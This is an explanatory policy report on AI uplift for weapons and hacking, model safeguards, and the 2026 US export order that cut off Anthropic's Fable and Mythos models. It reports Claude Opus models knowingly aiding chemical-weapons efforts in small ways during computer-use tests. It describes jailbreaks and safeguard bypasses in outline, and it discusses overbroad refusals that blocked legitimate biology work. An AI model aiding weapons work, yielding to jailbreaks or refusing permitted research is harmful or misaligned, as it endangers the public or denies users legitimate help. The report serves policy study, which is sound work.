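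| Biological | Designing proteins, searching the literature, automating laboratory work | Growing an agent and keeping it effective until its release |
| Chemical | Predicting toxicity, planning synthesis, finding suppliers | Obtaining ingredients in quantity and handling them safely |

The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed broadly agreed that AI was "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected the biggest gains to go to states that already had experts, money and secret data. In biology, they also expected AI to be especially useful to trained scientists who lacked weaponisation knowledge. Many doubted that novices would get far, reasoning that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. They saw disinformation, such as false reports about an outbreak, and help with planning an attack as the most immediate dangers.

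Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI's effect on WMD was evolutionary but not yet revolutionary. They also stressed attackers' intent, which much of the literature on AI and biology neglects. Few non-state groups have gone beyond an interest in biological weapons, even though relevant information has become easier to find over three decades, and most attackers prefer methods they already know.

Bajema and Zarka collected these informed opinions because there are hardly any real cases to study. The opinions are a good guide to where the obstacles lie, but less reliable on how much a particular model lowers them, and the models have improved a great deal since the survey.

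### Trials with novices

Experiments give very different answers depending on whether people work at a computer or a laboratory bench.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about troubleshooting practical problems in virus research rather than recalling textbook facts. Expert virologists with internet access answered about 22% correctly in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% correctly and outscored 94% of the experts. This suggests that models learn some practical laboratory knowledge.

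In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the AI-assisted novices beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the AI-assisted novices, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

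The effect was much weaker in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together imitated building a virus from genetic material. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

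So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further before failing. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices a little or more than doubled their chances.

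The laboratory result supports the Vienna experts' view that hands-on skill is a serious barrier. But both trials tested novices, the group the experts expected to benefit least. Neither shows how much a model could help a trained biologist who knows how to grow viruses but has never tried to make a weapon. The laboratory trial also used mid-2025 models, which newer ones have far surpassed.

### What the developers concluded about their own models

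Developers test their models for uplift before release and compare the results with danger thresholds they wrote themselves. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%, each with a margin of error of 13 points. Anthropic then activated its stricter CBRN protections, which it describes as a precaution, because rising test scores had made the danger harder to rule out.

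OpenAI made a similar decision that July about its ChatGPT Agent. It treated the system as "High" risk in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. Google reported soon afterwards that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

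In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model, Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic thought the model could not replace human expertise in developing chemical or biological weapons, but found it "difficult to say" whether this was also true for people with undergraduate-level knowledge. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning capabilities that the user "could not find anywhere else".

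The two assessments are compatible, because a model can surpass experts at some tasks without replacing a whole team. But the second assessment describes a much larger danger than the Vienna survey did. Anthropic tested the next model, Mythos 5.1, with expert attempts to misuse it, automated tests, and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but did not reach the company's next risk level.

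These thresholds are AI's closest equivalent to control-list entries for weapons knowledge, but they are much vaguer than the entry for reaction vessels. An engineer can measure whether a vessel holds more than 100 litres, but there is no comparable way to measure "significant" help, and the company that wants to sell the model makes the first judgement. Still, the thresholds track the danger more closely than chip speed does, which is what Gupta and Reddie wanted when they proposed regulating AI by tested ability.

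### How a service blocks a request

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse. Refusal training can fail when a model carries out a long task instead of answering a direct question. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways".

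Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. If a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Fable 5, the service sends the request to a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line instead. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 used a fast classifier to pick out biological content, then a slower model to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

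Users can sometimes phrase a request so that it gets past these defences, which is called a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a classifier system against 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts and found that it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge afterwards, four people still got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours rather than a single one.

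Anthropic guards against jailbreaks partly by blocking more than it needs to. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of requests that the service refuses even though they are probably harmless. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak may then reach only material inside the margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak by 30 June, but it thought that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible.

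The margin blocks many harmless questions for each dangerous one because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose a service receives a million biology questions a day and ten come from people planning harm. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others blocks about 10,000 harmless questions to stop nine dangerous ones. Flagging more questions might catch the tenth, but it would also block thousands more harmless ones.

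### Judging the customer

The same biology question can come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Even ordinary medicines can start with dangerous substances, as the blood-pressure drug captopril did with toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that processes only the text cannot reliably tell these purposes apart, so companies also look at the accounts sending the questions.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty in several investigations. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five case studies on biology. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives an organism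 new or stronger abilities.

Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate and shut it down anyway. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Anthropic as saying that those involved were "working scientists" and that it did not claim they intended harm. The cases are therefore evidence that skilled people evade access rules, but not that Anthropic stopped five weapons plots, as some of the headlines might suggest.

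AI companies can vet users, much as a DNA supplier can ask a laboratory what a worrying order is for. Anthropic offers two versions of one model: Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards for approved users. It invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply through separate verification programmes (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In 2025 OpenAI announced a comparable special-access programme for vetted life scientists.

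Anthropic continues to monitor Mythos customers after approving them. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic is introducing a system that runs automated checks on data in the customer's own storage, so that companies with confidential research can use the model without giving Anthropic a copy of that data. Export officials can rarely monitor buyers this closely. They may visit a reaction vessel once after delivery, if the buyer agrees, whereas an AI company can check every use of its product and cut off the customer immediately.

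These limits also give a private company much of a licensing officer's power. Bernstein could go to court to challenge the rule requiring a licence for his encryption program, because the government had imposed it. An AI company is a supplier, so a biologist it turns away usually has no comparable right to a published rule or an independent review.

### What governments test and require

The two main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute. Under voluntary agreements, companies give them access to models before release. The testers measure the models' dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards. In 2025, for example, the UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards.

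*Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. They found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. Safeguards had become harder to defeat, but seven hours is a modest obstacle for a state weapons programme.

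On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on promoting advanced AI innovation and security. Among other things, it set up a clearinghouse through which agencies handle software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had worked with the White House and several departments for about ten weeks as the government developed its approach. The company then promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance national-security capabilities, and to the models' safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help test them. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government research.

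These promises came at the end of a dispute in which the government restricted Fable 5 because of a reported bypass of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's account of a regulator's opinion, given when it needed that regulator's approval, though outside testers are still better placed than customers to judge the safeguards.

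The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, added more voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

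The European Union and California impose legal duties on AI developers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists CBRN weapons among four risks that they must always examine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

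California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

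Neither law specifies which questions a model may answer or requires a licence for each release. Developers choose their own safeguards and have to explain and follow them. CoCom's technical definitions for computers soon became obsolete. This approach avoids that problem, but it leaves regulators dependent on companies to describe the danger honestly.

### What the safeguards cost

The best evidence suggests that safeguards reduce performance only slightly for most users. It comes from Anthropic, which sells the same model with different levels of protection. Fable 5.2, the more protected version, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific computing tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The previous version had a larger gap on a coding test, 55.8% to 60.9%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

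Biologists lose much more than an average over many fields suggests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, though it had advertised the model's value for drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from AI researchers on learning that the model would pass biology and chemistry questions to an older one. In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, which cut diverted requests by about 85%. People could then get help with everyday medical questions, but Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

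Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered academic laboratories cheaper subscriptions and free credits, but limited those in biology and chemistry to Opus models while the company built an access programme with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled its first life scientists by the time it released Mythos 5.1, but at release that model was available only to a set of American organisations. A foreign laboratory could not use it, however harmless its work. Deemed-export rules, by contrast, let a university apply for a licence for a named foreign researcher.

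Some of the lost work could have been valuable. In a test with outside laboratories, Anthropic found that almost half of Mythos 5.1's protein designs attached to their intended targets, compared with 10% to 15% of typical designs. Getting a protein to attach to its target is an early step in developing many drugs. One target was a protein from the deadly Nipah virus, so a request for help with a possible Nipah treatment would involve the kind of virology that Fable diverts.

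The loss shrinks as the unrestricted fallback models improve. In a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. A biologist who has to use Opus gives up only a little ability on that task, provided Opus's own safeguards allow the request. If the gap were equally small for weapons work, diverting a dangerous request to Opus would also remove only a little ability, and Anthropic's protection would depend mostly on what Opus refuses.

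Narrow safeguards refuse few ordinary requests. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested refused an extra 0.38% of them and raised computing costs by 23.7%. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or 500 per million requests, with far less computing. The broad biology block on Fable 5 refused many more legitimate requests because it covered whole areas of science. Anthropic chose it to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months while it built something more precise.

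Companies also assign skilled staff to safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity protections by moving people from other teams. Legal compliance adds testing, documentation and incident reports. The largest developers can absorb these costs easily, and California's revenue threshold exempts smaller ones from the state's heaviest duties. The EU's computing threshold does not exempt a small company that trains a very large model, though few small companies can afford to train one.

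### Rivals without the same safeguards

The limits would have all these drawbacks and no benefit if a malicious user could simply go to another supplier. This is the old problem of foreign availability, and some rivals do have much weaker safeguards. When CAISI used a common jailbreak technique in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

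A weaker refusal matters only if the model can provide dangerous help. If a freely available model gives the same help as Fable, blocking Fable inconveniences honest customers and protects nobody. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in the jailbreak severity scale it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale's first criterion is how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. The others are how many dangerous tasks the jailbreak unlocks, how easy it is to use in an attack, and how easy it is to find.

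By that test, limits are worthwhile for abilities that only the best models have, and Anthropic says Fable's biological uplift comes from such abilities. The September report offers some indirect support, because the scientists it describes evaded regional blocks to use Claude when they could have used a model with fewer restrictions. They may have preferred Claude for reasons unrelated to dangerous biology, but they evidently did not think the alternatives were as good. A company that runs the service can also notice a suspicious pattern and warn the authorities, which nobody can do for an open-weight model on a private computer.

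Rivals can shorten the lead through distillation, which means training their own models on a restricted model's answers. Anthropic says that offenders often use thousands of fake accounts to do this, and that the resulting model may lack adequate safeguards. The company has made distillation harder by changing how new customers can use Claude's past reasoning. Blocking dangerous answers also helps, because rivals cannot train on answers the service never gives.

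The limits therefore delay access to dangerous advice, but probably not for long. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months on general tests. If biological ability follows the same pattern, a Chinese model would match the June 2026 version of Fable between October 2026 and August 2027. Its developer might add strong safeguards or keep the weights private, but several Chinese developers have published their models' weights. DNA screening is one of the main defences against someone who has obtained dangerous advice, but the new American rules on it do not take full effect until October 2027.

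## The US order of June 2026 on access to two AI models

AI companies usually decide who can use their models, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Officials feared hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction, but they used a tool of nonproliferation law to control something new, the use of a model that never left its developer's servers.

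### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, was open to the public. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use Mythos.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused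 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

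The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest where a user is, but not whether a user in Seattle is Canadian or American. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide, including for Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick reserved the right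 to change the licence requirements again.

Fable stayed off for a few more days. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

### The "is informed" letter

The June order was an unusual version of the catch-all control. BIS can impose a licence requirement by warning a company of a risk in what officials call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect without public consultation, and the government does not publish it.

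Such letters are normally much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent them to American companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers who might be involved in WMD work. They often come before a broader public rule. In the reaction-vessel example, BIS could tell the manufacturer that it needed a licence for any sale to the suspicious pesticide company, even of an 80-litre vessel. The manufacturer could go on selling to everyone else. The June letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world.

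Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the section of the 2018 export-control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was § 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

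The military-intelligence rule fits the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, points out that the rule covers specific countries, whereas the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that worry.

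The risk that Chinese or Russian agents could easily pose as customers from other countries might justify a broad order, but only if Anthropic could verify everyone's identity. Otherwise, an agent who can pose as a Canadian can probably pose as an American too and get around a ban on foreigners.

On the emerging-technology ground, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked on 18 June whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 law requires. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain permission. Without published criteria, other developers could not tell whether their own models might also be restricted.

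Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the regular control list. BIS would publish technical parameters that every developer could check. That would be fairer than a private letter, but officials would first have to define the dangerous ability, which they have struggled to do for most emerging technologies.

### Is an answer from a model an export?

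Fable's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, while customers abroad sent questions and received answers. Whether Commerce could regulate that exchange depends on what it thought Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, and the Biden administration's rescinded AI Diffusion Framework included a licence category for them. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that this could have denied model access to some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Over time, such a control would also make it harder for American AI companies to hire foreign experts.

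Individual answers might count as technology too. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, so instructions for using a controlled hacking tool could qualify, and the customer would clearly have received them. An order based on that theory would have to identify the controlled tools and the answers that help with them. Lutnick's letter identified neither, and it also blocked unrelated uses, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

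The letter restricted access to the model, but BIS has generally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting foreign customers use American software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

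In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see the bill as evidence that BIS did not clearly have that authority. This is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

For a foreigner inside the United States, the dispute is over what counts as a "release" under the deemed-export rule. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the technology. For example, a visitor may learn a great deal about how to build a reaction vessel by studying its specifications, but little by walking past it. Harvard Law Review argues that Fable's customers are more like the visitor walking past, since they never see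 the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could answer that customers can learn a model's abilities without seeing inside it. Rivals can do this through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's outputs, and Anthropic has complained about it. But American law already treats a similar risk leniently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the barely readable form that computers run, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not turn access into a release either.

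The comparison works less well for customers abroad, because sending controlled object code out of the country can be an export, though Anthropic was sending them answers rather than the program. Export law depends on whether someone has received an item or learned how it works, which is a problem for Commerce because officials were worried about what customers could do with a model they never possessed. *The LLM Mirage*, which Reddie wrote with another researcher, proposed regulating AI by tested ability. For Reddie, the dispute raises the question of whether rules for controlling things can govern capabilities.

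Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exemption for published software, since Fable was widely available. That argument looks weak because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable without publishing the software or the weights.

Sanctions law might have given the government firmer authority over cloud services. The Treasury already uses it to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

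Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that builds software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the 2018 export-control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported.

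The government withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on it. The main legal question therefore remains open, as it did after the Bernstein case over encryption. In August 2026 Anthropic won a separate case over the War Department's decision to label the company a national security risk, described in the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department’s designation of Anthropic*.

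### How the multilateral tests apply to AI

Other governments that follow the supplier groups' lists would have had trouble controlling Fable by the usual route. The multilateral tests are whether software was "specially designed" for a listed item and whether technology is "required" for that item's controlled performance. SIPRI explains how officials can look for signs of purpose at each stage of building an AI system.

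Suppose that a control list covers a missile guidance system and that engineers want it to recognise warships. The tests would probably produce these results:

| What the engineers obtain | Does the list control it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A standard machine-learning algorithm | No | It has countless other uses |
| Ordinary photographs of ships | No | Nothing connects them to the guidance system |
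| Photographs selected and labelled to teach the system to find warships | Possibly | The preparation reflects the intended use |
| A model trained on those photographs for the guidance system | Probably | Someone specially designed it for a listed item |
| A general model that helps them write code | No | Nobody designed it for the guidance system |

The tests work best for specialised systems. Many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own training data, which makes a system's purpose easier to establish. But governments interpret "specially designed" differently, so the same model could need a licence in one country but not in another. The international definition of technical data also includes "models", but that wording predates systems like Fable. Mayer Brown traces the same word in the American rules back to at least 1996.

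Fable resembles the general model in the last row of the table. It could help someone write the kind of hacking software that Wassenaar members agreed to control in 2013, but Anthropic had not specially designed it for that purpose. The same is true of most advanced models that can write code, so if this ability alone were enough to justify control, the rule would cover much of the AI industry.

SIPRI warns that controlling every transfer of widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. It recommends clearer guidance on the two tests, list entries for specific sensitive uses such as facial recognition, and stricter military end-use controls for high-risk customers and destinations. The June order took nearly the opposite approach by restricting a general-purpose model for customers everywhere.

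### What the shutdown prevented

The security benefit of the order depends on what Fable could do that other available models could not. In tests after the shutdown, Anthropic found that its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the exploit code for one of these vulnerabilities.

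If those results are right, hackers could still do almost everything Amazon had described by using an American competitor's model, which the order did not cover, or a Chinese model, which the Commerce Department could not restrict. Under the usual test of foreign availability, that would be a strong argument against the control.

The results come from the company that wanted the order lifted, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers reported. Someone else might have used the same bypass, or a better one, to reach more dangerous abilities. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic maintains that it exposed none of Mythos's unique hacking abilities and gave access only to routine defensive work.

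*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a 2026 opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, makes a related but less clear-cut comparison between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview. It notes that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts when the UK AI Security Institute tested it. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview had completed the same test more often. GPT-5.5 therefore had the same broad ability but was not necessarily as reliable, and reliability could matter to an attacker.

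The order led Anthropic to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the benefit depends partly on Opus's safeguards.

The promises Anthropic made afterwards, including early government access to its most capable models, may prove more useful than the classifier. But they were not entirely a result of the order, because Anthropic had already been working with the government for nearly two years on testing models before release.

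### What the shutdown cost

No public estimate covers the whole cost of the shutdown. Anthropic said it had deployed the models to hundreds of millions of people, but they could still use its older models or those of other companies. Legion called its own harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". That seems exaggerated, since Fable had been available for only three days. A small software company might still fall behind a competitor that kept using the best tools, though.

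Cyber defenders also lost access to Mythos. The Foreign Policy In Focus article says Project Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back allies' cyber capabilities too. The order was meant to prevent hacking, but it also interrupted work that protects software from attack, and the partial release on 26 June restored that work only for selected American organisations.

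The order may do lasting damage to trust, because foreign customers such as hospitals and banks now know that Washington can cut off an American AI service without warning. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks customers abroad had good reason to question whether the United States was a reliable partner and American companies reliable suppliers. Still, a 19-day interruption is much less serious than the 15 years of controls that led satellite buyers to avoid American parts, and nobody has shown that many customers left Anthropic because of it.

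### When to control a capable model

The best argument for the order is that waiting could be worse. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) contrasts two possible rules. Under an incremental-risk rule, officials would control a model only if it gave an adversary significantly more ability than existing tools. Under a capability-based rule, they would control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models already had it.

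Anthropic's defence relies on the incremental-risk rule, under which controlling Fable achieves little if GPT-5.5 and Kimi can do the same thing. But officials cannot take a capability back once it has spread, and by the time they can prove that a model is uniquely dangerous, hackers may have used it. This argument for acting early is much stronger for model weights than for a hosted model. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, so officials could have monitored it while they checked Amazon's findings. But they could not have undone an attack or recovered answers that a competitor had copied.

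The capability-based rule is also easier for officials to apply, which Hoefer thinks may lead them to choose it by default. They need to know only what one model can do, whereas the other rule requires current knowledge of rival models worldwide. The drawback is that nearly every advanced model has some ability that could help an attacker. Hoefer argues that the government can already test models but still needs a published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

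Some export lawyers saw the order as a natural use of existing law. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This argument justifies controlling some AI software, but it leaves open whether remote access is an export and why the ban had to cover every foreigner.

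Anthropic itself supports government power to stop dangerous releases. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials should be able to block models that outside testing showed to be unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

The June order offered little such protection. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the War Department over the national-security-risk label. The department's head, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the export order. That does not prove that Commerce acted for political reasons, but public criteria would have made it easier to check whether it did.

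Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under President George W. Bush, criticised the administration for "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Padilla pointed out that the same agency was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The two policies are hard to reconcile, because Commerce stopped a Canadian programmer from using Fable while licensing Chinese companies to buy chips that could train a competing model.

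In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) objects more broadly that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. The encryption controls support that view, although they did delay the spread of strong encryption for a time. A hosted model is an unusual case, because the company can cut off access even though the product is digital. Commerce easily stopped Anthropic's customers from using Fable, but it had no similar way to stop them from getting the same help elsewhere.

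### The November rule on remote computing

BIS later took a more conventional approach to remote access. On 15 November 2026 it released a rule intended to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

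The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

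This approach largely avoids the argument over whether using a computer remotely is an export, because the chip is a physical item that BIS already controls and the rule restricts what a data centre may use it for. The rule applies to a defined group of customers and gives companies a published text to follow. A data-centre operator still has to find out who ultimately controls its customers, which may be difficult when those customers rent through intermediaries. But checking a company's ownership is easier than checking the nationality of every person who uses a chatbot.

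## China's draft controls on model weights and the problem of published models

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule on remote computing, China proposed export controls on its own AI. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but developers would need permission to move a powerful model abroad, which is nearly the reverse of the June order against Anthropic. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, however, and licensing would not remove the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

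### What the draft would restrict

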